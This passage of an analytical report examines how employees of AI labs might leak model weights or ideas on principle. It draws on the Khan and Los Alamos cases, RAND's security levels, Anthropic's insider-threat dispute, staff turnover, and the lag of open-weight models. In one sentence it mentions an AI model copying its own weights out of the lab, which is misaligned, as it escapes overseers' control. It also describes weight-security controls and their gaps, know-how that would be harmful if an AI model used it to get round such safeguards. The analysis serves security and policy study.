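Pakistan copied the Dutch and German machines. According to Khan, it first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had a weapon ready by December 1984 (Aftergood 2009, *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*). Khan could lawfully have gone home with his training and tried to build a centrifuge from general knowledge, and he later implied that he had. But no one offered Pakistan a legal way to get designs like Urenco's for a bomb.

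Khan appealed to fairness between nations. Writing in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, he asked whether the Americans and British were "God-appointed guardians of the world", as quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *A. Q. Khan*. He also spoke bitterly of Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971, which he had watched from Belgium. Nothing suggests that Pakistan paid him for the first designs, and he risked prison to get them.

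Khan was also ambitious from the beginning. In his letter to Bhutto, he complained that a Pakistani steel mill had turned him down for a job seven years earlier. Within months of his return, Bhutto gave him control of the uranium programme, and he later ran a laboratory named after him. Pollack (2012), in *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, sees a craving for respect behind both Khan's patriotism and his pursuit of money.

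From the 1980s Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistani investigators found that he owned several expensive houses and had $8 million in the bank. Someone who only objected to a few countries controlling nuclear technology would have had no reason to charge so much for sharing it. Pollack suspects that an unidentified fourth customer was India, the enemy Khan said he was protecting Pakistan from. The original leak can count as partly principled, because Khan would probably have taken the first designs without any prospect of payment, but the later sales can't.

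### What carries over to model weights

Building a bomb from stolen designs took years, which gave governments time to react. The Soviet Union used an estimated 600,000 people to build its bomb, and Pakistan bought equipment from hundreds of companies in twenty or more countries, according to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*. Khan admitted that Pakistan could not have made the parts itself. Each purchase was a chance for someone to notice and a government to stop it, though governments missed many.

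Weights need computing power but no factory, so in this respect they are more like the RC4 code, which worked the day it appeared. A lab that discovered a handover a year later, as the Dutch did with Khan, would be too late to stop the recipient from using the model.

The material in these cases was much easier to remove than model weights, however. Hall's first leak fitted on a piece of paper and RC4 fitted in an email, whereas the weights of a frontier model may fill terabytes. The old cases are therefore a better guide to how easily someone could take algorithmic insights out of a lab than to how easily they could take weights.

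Each leaker's beliefs affected who got the technology. Hall and Khan each wanted to strengthen a particular country and secretly gave it their material, while Gilmore and the RC4 poster wanted anyone to have theirs. The secret handovers took a year or more to attract suspicion, while the publications drew attention within days. Model weights given secretly to one country should likewise take longer to attract notice than weights published openly.

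Colleagues and security checks gave little warning in any of the secret cases. Bethe thought Fuchs was entirely loyal, and the Dutch security service found nothing suspicious when it looked into Khan before FDO gave him access. Limits on what each person could see would have helped more. FDO's rules limited what Khan could see, and the Dutch would have lost much less if his colleagues had enforced them.

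These cases don't show how many people are tempted to leak and decide against it. Historians find leakers through decoded telegrams, confessions and suspicious purchases, none of which would identify a physicist who agreed with Hall and did nothing. Many atomic scientists wanted to share nuclear knowledge with other countries, and they campaigned for it openly after the war. People also write few books about secret projects that never leaked. A leak rate taken from Los Alamos, a famous failure of secrecy, may therefore be well above the rate in an ordinary secret laboratory.

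## How hard it is for an employee to copy the weights

An employee who wanted to leak a frontier model would have to move a very large file out of a company that watches it closely. Whether they could do it alone depends on who can read the whole file and what the lab lets those people do with it. Labs disclose little about either, so the fullest guide is RAND's 2024 account of what good protection would involve.

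### One file on many machines

Weights are as easy to copy as any other computer file. Copying them leaves the original in place, and one successful copy is enough to make any number of others.

A lab can't lock the weights away in one place. RAND lists five settings in which a company may need them: training, research, the company's own use, the service it sells to the public, and installations run by another organisation. The lab has to serve a popular model to customers at all hours, so it keeps the weights on many machines, often in a cloud company's data centres.

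The size of the file makes copying harder. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A pocket-sized drive can hold that much, but it is a lot for one person to send out of a company. An employee who normally sends a gigabyte a day to outside addresses would need almost three years to send a terabyte at that rate, so a single transfer of that size would stand out from their usual traffic.

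This comparison helps only if the lab knows where its weights are and what normal traffic looks like. Machines inside a data centre constantly exchange terabytes as they load models and save training results. RAND therefore wants labs to keep every copy on a limited number of servers, never on laptops, and to record each time someone uses the weights. It calls this a precondition for many other protections.

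The size of model weights may not always protect them. RAND expected frontier models to keep growing, but warned that limits on outgoing data might no longer work as a defence if much smaller models became dangerous. OpenAI's gpt-oss is already quite capable at roughly 65 gigabytes.

### What each security level assumes about staff

RAND based its five security levels largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four others used to work at one. Six worked on information security for governments, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts rated how feasible 38 ways of stealing weights would be for attackers of different strengths. RAND then worked out what a lab would need to stop each kind of attacker.

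| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources RAND assumes | What it means for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic access rules and security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, with a log of access; no protection against insiders |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with less money but good access | Fewer authorised people, tools that resist copying, joint approval, an insider threat programme |
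| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Integrity tests; no one or two people can reach the machines unchecked |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Supervision of everyone who has access |

At SL2, a lab may give the whole relevant development team access to the weights. The lab logs what they do, but RAND did not design this level to stop them from copying the weights, and RAND calls insiders "one of the biggest risks" for a system at SL2. A lab could therefore fully meet SL2 and keep out most professional hackers, but still have to trust its own engineers not to copy the weights.

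SL3 greatly reduces the number of people a lab has to trust. RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights, and only through a channel that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly, on a network cut off from the outside, and at most 20 could make copies.

If each person with access had a one per cent chance of wrongly deciding to leak, a cap that cut their number from 200 to 20 would lower the chance of at least one leak from about 87 per cent to about 18 per cent.

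At SL3, RAND also wants authorised people to reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and it suggests three designs. A lab can restrict staff to functions that its security team has checked, such as sending text to the model and reading the reply. It can let them run any code they like on a secure server but cap the output. Or it can let them work freely on isolated machines, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. RAND's example of an output cap is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a year's output would be about 3.5 gigabytes, roughly a third of one per cent of a one-terabyte model.

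Sometimes a lab does need a full copy, for instance to set up a new data centre. At SL3, several people must approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. This is a strong defence against someone acting alone. If one person in a thousand would help with a leak, there is a one-in-a-million chance that two people picked at random would both help. The chance is higher for colleagues who share a cause, but the leaker would still have to reveal the plan to someone who might report it.

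The last part of SL3 is an insider threat programme of vetting, training and ways to report concerns. RAND recommends background checks for all employees, and a thorough screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It cites a US Defense Department finding that someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. That supports training people to report what they see, but most cases had no such warning on record.

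Training could also protect people who believe in openness from being deceived. RAND points out that a foreign agent can hide who they are and choose a story to suit the employee. The agent can pose as a fellow campaigner to someone who thinks the lab should be more transparent. An engineer who thought they were helping university scientists might be supplying an intelligence service.

RAND describes concern about insiders as "an emerging point of consensus" among its experts, who generally agreed that labs should make significant efforts to reduce the risk. This is good evidence of what well-placed people worry about, but weaker evidence of how often employees would leak on principle, because the experts were considering every kind of insider, including people who took bribes or faced threats.

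Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease the conflict, since a researcher who can run experiments without being able to copy the model poses much less risk.

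### What the labs have disclosed

RAND did not grade individual companies, but many of its experts believed that AI developers had already adopted many of the measures, especially those at the lower levels. Two years later, another RAND team thought most frontier developers might already have the basic protections (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). A reasonable guess is that the leading labs now meet most of SL2 and some of SL3, but there is too little public evidence to place any one of them with confidence.

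Labs do not appear to publish how many people can read a leading model's weights, a figure that would be especially useful for judging the risk. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) ask developers to report roughly how many employees and contractors can use a model, how many can retrain it and how many can reach its weights, including the weights of capable models the lab has retired.

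Even if labs did this, the public might never see the figures. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies send regulators information about insider threats in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could learn from the details. Anthropic has already removed passages from a report, published in February 2026, on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 because it thought they could help people misuse the model or would reveal commercial secrets. It let its technical staff read the removed passages and planned to show them to some outside reviewers.

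Regulators have begun to address insider threats, though mostly in broad terms. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect their models against insider threats and describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office. Laws in California and New York require developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but let them decide much of what to report. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards should withstand malicious people inside and outside the company, but the framework gives the public no way to check whether they do.

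Labs also have a newer reason to restrict access to weights. They are giving AI models more work inside the company, and a model might try to copy its own weights elsewhere. In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic included weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by a model. Many of the same controls apply whether an employee or a program tries to access the weights, so spending on one problem should help with the other.

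An incident with contractors in spring 2026 was a limited test of these defences. A few people at companies that label data for Anthropic got a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access lasted several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. This may be the same episode as the Discord group's use of Mythos.

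The company said that no one took any weights, and The Next Web accepted its account. That is encouraging, since it suggests that people could misuse the model for weeks without getting any closer to copying the weights. But the contractors had no direct access to the weights, and there is no sign that they wanted them. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what an engineer with direct access could do.

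Several of the strongest protections still need to be built. Gekker and colleagues include tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights and agreed methods for auditing AI companies in their top ten priorities. They rank confidential computing fourth. With this technique, the hardware protects data even while a program is using it, which could limit what both the lab's staff and a cloud company's staff can see. RAND's experts overwhelmingly backed it in 2024, when it was not yet ready for everyday use with AI chips. Some of Gekker's co-authors work for a firm that sells security testing and audits to AI labs, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

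### The dispute over Anthropic's 2025 standard

Anthropic has its own scale of protection, called AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the third level, ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the aims are to make its models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to keep people from illicitly obtaining the weights. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's similarly named SL3, and the two differ most over insiders.

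Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protection its models need, says that ASL-3 should make the company highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. An update on 14 May 2025, the same month as the Opus 4 release, excluded insiders compromised by a state and "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 should protect against.

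Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as any insider who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, however much they know about security. The standard still applies to other employees. Anthropic therefore no longer committed to stopping the people best placed to copy a model.

A critic outside the company objected that this definition was far too broad. The critic guessed that it might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would have expected perhaps 50 to 100. The critic also asked about the cloud companies, some of them Anthropic's competitors, whose data centres run its models. If their staff did not count as insiders, Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from any espionage team those companies might assemble. The critic doubted that Anthropic could do so and concluded that it was probably breaking its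 own policy.

An Anthropic employee replied that "insider" naturally means anyone with authorised access, wherever they work, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access to the weights. The standard still covered people at partners who could reach the machines but had no authority to use the weights. The employee thought Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but did not know every detail of how the company had checked its partners' security. The employee had also taken the policy to mean access to the weights themselves, and could not explain why it referred to systems that process weights.

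The employee defended both the exclusion and the wording. They argued that for models of that ability, the main danger came from individual terrorists and small groups, whom ordinary security should keep out. A company also has commercial reasons to limit access to a few well-vetted people, so a formal commitment would add relatively little. The employee offered to press for clearer wording, but the two did not settle whether Anthropic was meeting its policy.

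The argument about terrorists is weaker for principled leaks. A terrorist group has to break into the lab, but an openness advocate may already work there. If the advocate published the weights, anyone could download them, including terrorists. The argument about commercial interest is more convincing, because a leak would cost Anthropic a lot of money regardless of its policy. Outsiders still have to take this argument on trust, because neither side of the dispute could say how many people had access.

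As of February 2026, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard still did not cover sophisticated insiders because, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues quote this as a leading developer admitting the limits of its defences. Anthropic could still have had useful controls against these insiders, but it was relying partly on their honesty and their fear of the consequences.

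### Ideas are harder to contain than weights

A lab can at least store its weights on guarded servers, but the algorithmic insights behind the model are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect these insights with help from 20 experts. They identified 44 ways someone could obtain them, compared with the 38 that RAND had listed for weights.

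Size gives ideas almost no protection, because some of the most valuable ones are also the simplest to explain. The attention mechanism, which lets a language model weigh each part of a text against the others, made today's models possible. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that such an idea could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The participants consistently rated human contact as the most serious threat, including employees accidentally saying too much.

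A lab's research insights can be worth more than any one of its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival that learned eight months' worth of a lab's improvements could therefore train an equally good model with about half the computing, and use the same methods in later models.

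Only an organisation that can train its own models can use a lab's training methods, so leaking methods and leaking weights would suit people with different convictions. Someone who wants ordinary people to own a powerful model would achieve little by describing how the lab trained it. Someone who fears that one company is pulling too far ahead, however, could help a competitor a good deal just by talking, without getting past any of the controls on the weights.

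For many insiders who think their lab is too secretive, leaking ideas is easier than leaking weights and leaves less evidence. Tighter control of weights may lead some people who would have considered a principled leak to share ideas instead. The public would be safer from the immediate release of a dangerous model, but the lab might still lose its lead.

### What tighter security costs

Strong protection for weights hinders research. RAND notes that many of the tools researchers use to find faults in models, or to study how they work inside, need full access to the weights and so would not meet SL3. A lab would have to rebuild these tools or move the work to isolated machines. This would slow down safety researchers, among others, because their work depends on looking inside the model. Reviews before sensitive actions would add more delays.

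Security also takes a lot of staff. At SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. A lab with 4,000 employees would need 200 security staff.

Protecting ideas would disrupt daily work even more, because a lab would have to control what people say to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments and telling people only what they need for their own. At their third level, meant to stop insiders, a lab would classify documents by sensitivity and ban personal devices from research. At the fourth, it would review employees' publications, set rules for their social media, restrict their foreign travel and require them to report certain relationships. The fifth includes living quarters on site.

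Compartments also hinder research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams. A lab that kept those teams apart might protect each idea better but produce fewer ideas. The change could also give employees who expected something like a university department the same sort of grievance that the labs' tighter publication rules have caused.

The experts in both RAND studies took these drawbacks seriously. In the 2024 study, the most controversial measures at the two highest levels were those likely to harm "productivity, collaboration, and culture", and people differed widely on how costly and how useful they expected the measures to be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a narrower disagreement. Their experts generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, whichever point they stressed, but disagreed about whether the protection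 was worth the disruption.

All of this is expert opinion. Neither study measured how much a lab's research slowed after it tightened security, or whether its staff became less loyal. Heavy monitoring would plausibly weaken trust, and some of the people who said so have run security at AI companies. But the studies don't support a numerical estimate of the effect, and it could be small in a lab whose staff already think their work is dangerous in the wrong hands.

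Trust matters to security because labs rely on employees to report problems. If staff see the security team as an opponent, they may stop reporting a colleague's odd behaviour or admitting their own mistakes. A few might also feel that a company that treats them as suspects no longer deserves their loyalty. For someone who already thought the lab was wrong to withhold its models, losing that loyalty could remove a reason not to leak them.

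Requiring two people to approve every copy strains trust much less than vetting employees for their opinions. The rule applies to the chief scientist as well as the newest engineer, so it doesn't single anyone out, and it works whatever a leaker's motive. Software that lets researchers use a model without copying it has the same advantages. Support for openness is common among AI researchers, so a lab that screened for it would offend many trustworthy people and teach the rest to keep quiet about their views. Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class vetting cannot remove the insider risk, which is another reason to rely first on limiting what any one person can do.

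Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include whistleblower protection among the measures at their second level, many of which they think cost little compared with their benefits. An employee who disagrees with the lab's policy may be less likely to take the weights if they can object without losing their job.

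## Staff turnover and the lawful alternatives to leaking

Someone who thinks their lab is wrong to withhold its models can resign, or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when their organisation gets worse. A leaker keeps the insider's position that exit would give up, and overrules the employer instead of trying to persuade it. So people should be less tempted to leak where exit and voice work well, and many AI researchers have unusually good access to both.

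### How often staff leave

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, counted how many of the people the labs hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept the most and Meta the fewest. The losses were heaviest in some of the best-known teams. Only three of the 14 people who wrote Meta's LLaMA paper still worked at the company, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

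Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki measures the ratio of people joining each company to people leaving it. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

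| Lab | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Average yearly loss this implies | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

A high ratio of arrivals to departures can simply mean that a lab is hiring fast. Zeki also found that OpenAI's research and engineering staff had grown by about 97 per cent a year since 2022. With 5.7 arrivals for every departure, the net gain is 4.7 people per departure, so growth of 97 per cent implies that about a fifth of the staff at the start of a year leave during it. The same calculation for Anthropic, which grew by 152 per cent a year, gives about 7 per cent. These figures are rough, because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025,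 but they are close to SignalFire's, which makes both more believable.

Neither firm's published figures show how many of the people who left could read a model's weights. Staff with that access might leave less often than other staff if labs reserve it for people they have known for years, or more often if rivals try hardest to hire them.

### What turnover does to the risk

Turnover increases the number of people who have had a chance to copy the weights. Suppose 100 people at a lab can copy them at any one time, and the lab replaces the 18 who leave each year. After five years, 190 people will have had that chance.

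Whether higher turnover makes a leak more likely depends on how people become leakers. If a small, fixed share of people would leak whenever they had the chance, giving access to 190 people is nearly twice as risky as giving it to 100. If people instead become leakers slowly, as their grievances build up, the total time people have access matters more, and that is 500 person-years in either case. A lab with high turnover might even be safer, because fewer people would stay long enough to become bitter.

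The risk is higher just before someone leaves. Researchers in Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, who collect cases of insider crime, found that employees who steal intellectual property often do it within about a month of leaving. By then they have less to lose at work and know their access is about to end. A lab can cut off a person's access to weights the day they give notice, but people usually decide to leave before they tell anyone.

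Many thieves in such cases wanted material for a new job or their own business, so the pattern may be weaker for people who act on principle. An openness advocate leaving for a lab that publishes its models has little reason to take a closed model along. The new employer could not lawfully use it, and the theft might end the advocate's career.

Departures also remove people who might have leaked. Someone who leaves can no longer access the weights, unless they took a copy beforehand or the lab forgot to close an account. Because people who strongly object to secrecy are among the most likely to leave, a departure over openness should, on average, remove more risk than the replacement adds, though nobody has measured this.

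Fast growth may worry a security team more than departures do. At Anthropic's growth rate, about 60 per cent of the research and engineering staff at any time would have arrived in the previous year. Those newcomers accepted the lab's terms recently, which should make them less likely to feel betrayed. But their colleagues do not know them well, so they would be slower to notice if a newcomer started behaving oddly.

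### Leaving for a lab that releases weights

An openness advocate who resigns could work for many other organisations. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture, Lambert (2026) listed Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) among the companies that publish weights. He separately listed organisations that also publish training data and code, including EleutherAI and the non-profit institute Ai2. A researcher who wants other scientists to be able to reproduce all of their work would be happier at one of those than at a company that releases only the weights. Stoltz and colleagues add IBM, Nvidia and a Swiss national project to the list of possible employers.

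Mistral's founders are the clearest example of people who left large labs and then published weights. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where both had worked on LLaMA. So many people left Meta's research laboratory at that time that the newsletter SemiAnalysis refers to a "Mistral exodus". The company released its first model in September 2023, about five months after its founding, and announced it by posting a torrent link. Someone had leaked LLaMA by torrent six months earlier, but Mistral's founders had the right to share their model, and investors had paid them to build it.

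However, Meta was about to publish Llama 2 when Lample and Lacroix left, so they were not escaping from a closed lab. They seem to have wanted their own company at least as much as openness.

The founders of Reflection AI are a weaker example. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024, and their company began by building AI agents that write software. In October 2025 it announced $2 billion in funding and a plan to build frontier open-weight models. The founders had left DeepMind well over a year earlier, so the plan is poor evidence of why they left. The funding does show that people who know how a closed lab works can raise a lot of money to build an open alternative.

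Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory and is one of the best-known advocates of open research, left at the end of 2025. He stressed a scientific reason for leaving. He thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and he started a company to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Meta was moving from the open Llama models to closed ones at the time, and his disagreement with the company over openness may have made it easier to go.

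Most people who leave a closed lab go to another one. Nolan reported that of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Some of those who left were unhappy about DeepMind's tighter publication rules, but many of them evidently cared more about pay, shares or the chance to work on a leading model than about whether outsiders could download it.

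Leaving is also easier for some insiders than for others. A famous researcher can raise money within weeks, while an engineer who maintains storage systems may have better access to the weights but no investors. A foreign employee on an American H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor or leave the country. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, but Google DeepMind has held some British staff to them for up to a year. Some of the people who find it hardest to leave may also be angry that their own countries have been shut out.

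Someone who leaves lawfully can also change their mind and return, whereas no lab would rehire someone it knew had leaked its weights. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng, who had left OpenAI and co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI.

### Arguing inside the lab and in public

Hirschman thought that exit could weaken voice, because the people who care most about an organisation's faults are often the first to go. But he also saw that managers listen harder to people who could leave. Leading AI researchers are in this position. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes scientists who openly criticise their employers' plans on social media and are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

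Their criticism appears to have had some effect. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had attacked. Employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting bills in Illinois and California. The company welcomed the debate but said the advance of its own technology drove its positions. Both explanations may be true, and executives also had political reasons to change course.

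Other employees have found raising concerns internally much less useful. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese-language blog post, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff complained that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. The interviewees' reasons for leaving included fear that the technology would get out of control and opposition to military work. One described their plan as not wanting to take part, resigning, probably telling everyone, and then having no idea what to do next.

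That plan combines exit with voice, and Jacob Coxon followed something like it. He worked on making models more capable, first at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic. He resigned after four months there because the next models frightened him, and he publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices. Several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. Coxon had become convinced that his employer was doing something dangerous, and he could say so without taking any files.

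According to 不懂经, a lab may let departing staff keep shares they have already earned only if they promise not to criticise it. OpenAI used such terms until May 2024, when press reports about them led it to drop them and release most former employees from the promise. Such terms discourage lawful protest but do little to stop anonymous leaks, so a lab worried about leaks has a reason to avoid them.

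The largest collective appeal so far has been "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 petition. Willison reported that it had 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. They asked only for the means to slow down later, although many people described the petition as a call to slow down. Andrew Trask compared the early signatures with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. In his figures, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

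That petition was not about open weights, and neither was an earlier letter in which hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees opposed looser limits on military AI. The military letter was titled "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. There is no publicly known letter on a similar scale in which employees of closed labs ask their own employers to publish their best models.

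This silence is meaningful because lab staff have organised over other things that worry them, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the pacing petition, so signing it pleased management, whereas demanding the release of the weights would threaten the company's income and the value of everyone's shares. Supporters of openness may also prefer to argue quietly, and OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 gave them some reason to think this could work.

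OpenAI dismissed three researchers on 1 October 2026. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that all three worked on safety and that the company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

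If the accusation is true, three people at one frontier lab broke its rules within a short time, probably out of conviction. That makes it harder to believe that frontier lab staff never do this. But giving information to a safety group is a much smaller step than releasing a model, and people who want more caution would be unlikely to release one.

### Rebuilding a model instead of taking it

Someone outside a lab can also make a closed model's abilities public by building an equivalent. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, did this in August 2019. They published their own version of GPT-2, the same size as the largest model, which OpenAI withheld until November.

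Gokaslan and Cohen started from OpenAI's paper, which described GPT-2's architecture and how the company had chosen its training text. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted for, so they gathered a similar collection. They then adapted the published code of another language model and trained theirs on about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. The result performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they tried. They had achieved nearly everything that a leak would have, without access to OpenAI's files and without breaking a promise.

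Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had tried the same thing a few months earlier and announced that he would publish his version. After talking with OpenAI staff and others, he decided against it. He still thought GPT-2 fairly harmless, but had come to believe that researchers should be free to hold a model back without someone else immediately undoing the decision. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which has published many open models, so he had not turned against openness. Others were able to persuade him partly because he had announced his plan, which a leaker could hardly do.

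Two graduates could not rebuild a frontier model today, so companies now do this work. DeepSeek did it with R1, a model released in January 2025 that reasons through problems before answering. American trade secret law allows independent invention and reverse engineering, although a company that trains on a rival's outputs may break the rival's terms of use. An insider who wants the public to have a model like their employer's can therefore expect that someone else will probably build one, so the important question is how long that will take.

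### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, answered this by comparing scores on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led the index with 368.

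The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, then shrinks suddenly. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. At their releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. The gap has therefore gone up and down for more than two years without open models catching up or falling far behind.

Other measurements give a longer gap, particularly for dangerous skills:

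| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | about 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | about 6 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

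The research group Epoch AI put the general gap between open models and the frontier at about three months in October 2025, according to its *Open-weight models*. It calculated that the four-month gap in 2026 was about equal to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and said it was narrowing. Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months falls within that range and is based on different tests, so it doesn't show that the trend has reversed.

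All these figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a company trying to catch up has a strong reason to look good on them. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

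A gap of three or four months greatly weakens the case for leaking a model. The leaker would risk prison to give the public a model when an equally capable one would probably be available soon anyway. This argument against leaking is less convincing for cybersecurity, where the gap is about twice as long. A leak there would give the public more new capabilities, including more that criminals could use.

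Open models already help attackers considerably. In October 2026 Epoch's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. This suggests that a few months matter, because the attacks worked only until users received the fixes, and defenders with an earlier start would have had more time to prepare. It is weaker evidence for the argument a leaker might make, that secrecy protects nobody.

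### What would make a leak more tempting

If the United States banned only Chinese open-weight models, the best American alternative would be Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka found to be 177 days behind, so law-abiding Americans would have to wait roughly twice as long. A wider ban would remove both options for people who had been content to wait or change jobs, because American labs could no longer publish weights and an advocate could not move to one that did.

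A ban would also deter some people. It would probably carry penalties, and it might follow a disaster that persuaded many advocates that open weights were dangerous. Copies of existing models would stay in circulation, and foreign developers would keep releasing new ones. Most likely, fewer insiders would favour a leak, but those who still did would feel more strongly about it.

Open models could become scarce even without a ban. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* argues that frontier models cost so much to build that investors will insist on keeping them closed. Meta has already invested in closed models, though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly argues for open ones. If Chinese companies also chose closed models, open models could trail closed ones by years instead of months.

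The other change to watch for is a lab keeping a frontier model to itself for a long time. Public comparisons would not include the model, because they cover only models that people can use. Competitors would also find it harder to match, since they can learn a lot from a model by studying its answers, and they would have no access to this one. An employee could then see a growing gap between the lab's models and everyone else's that the public did not know about.

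Shorter delays have not led to any known weight leaks. The limits on Claude Mythos Preview and the suspension of Fable 5 eased or ended fairly quickly, which gave employees who disliked them a reason to be patient.

### What whistleblower laws protect

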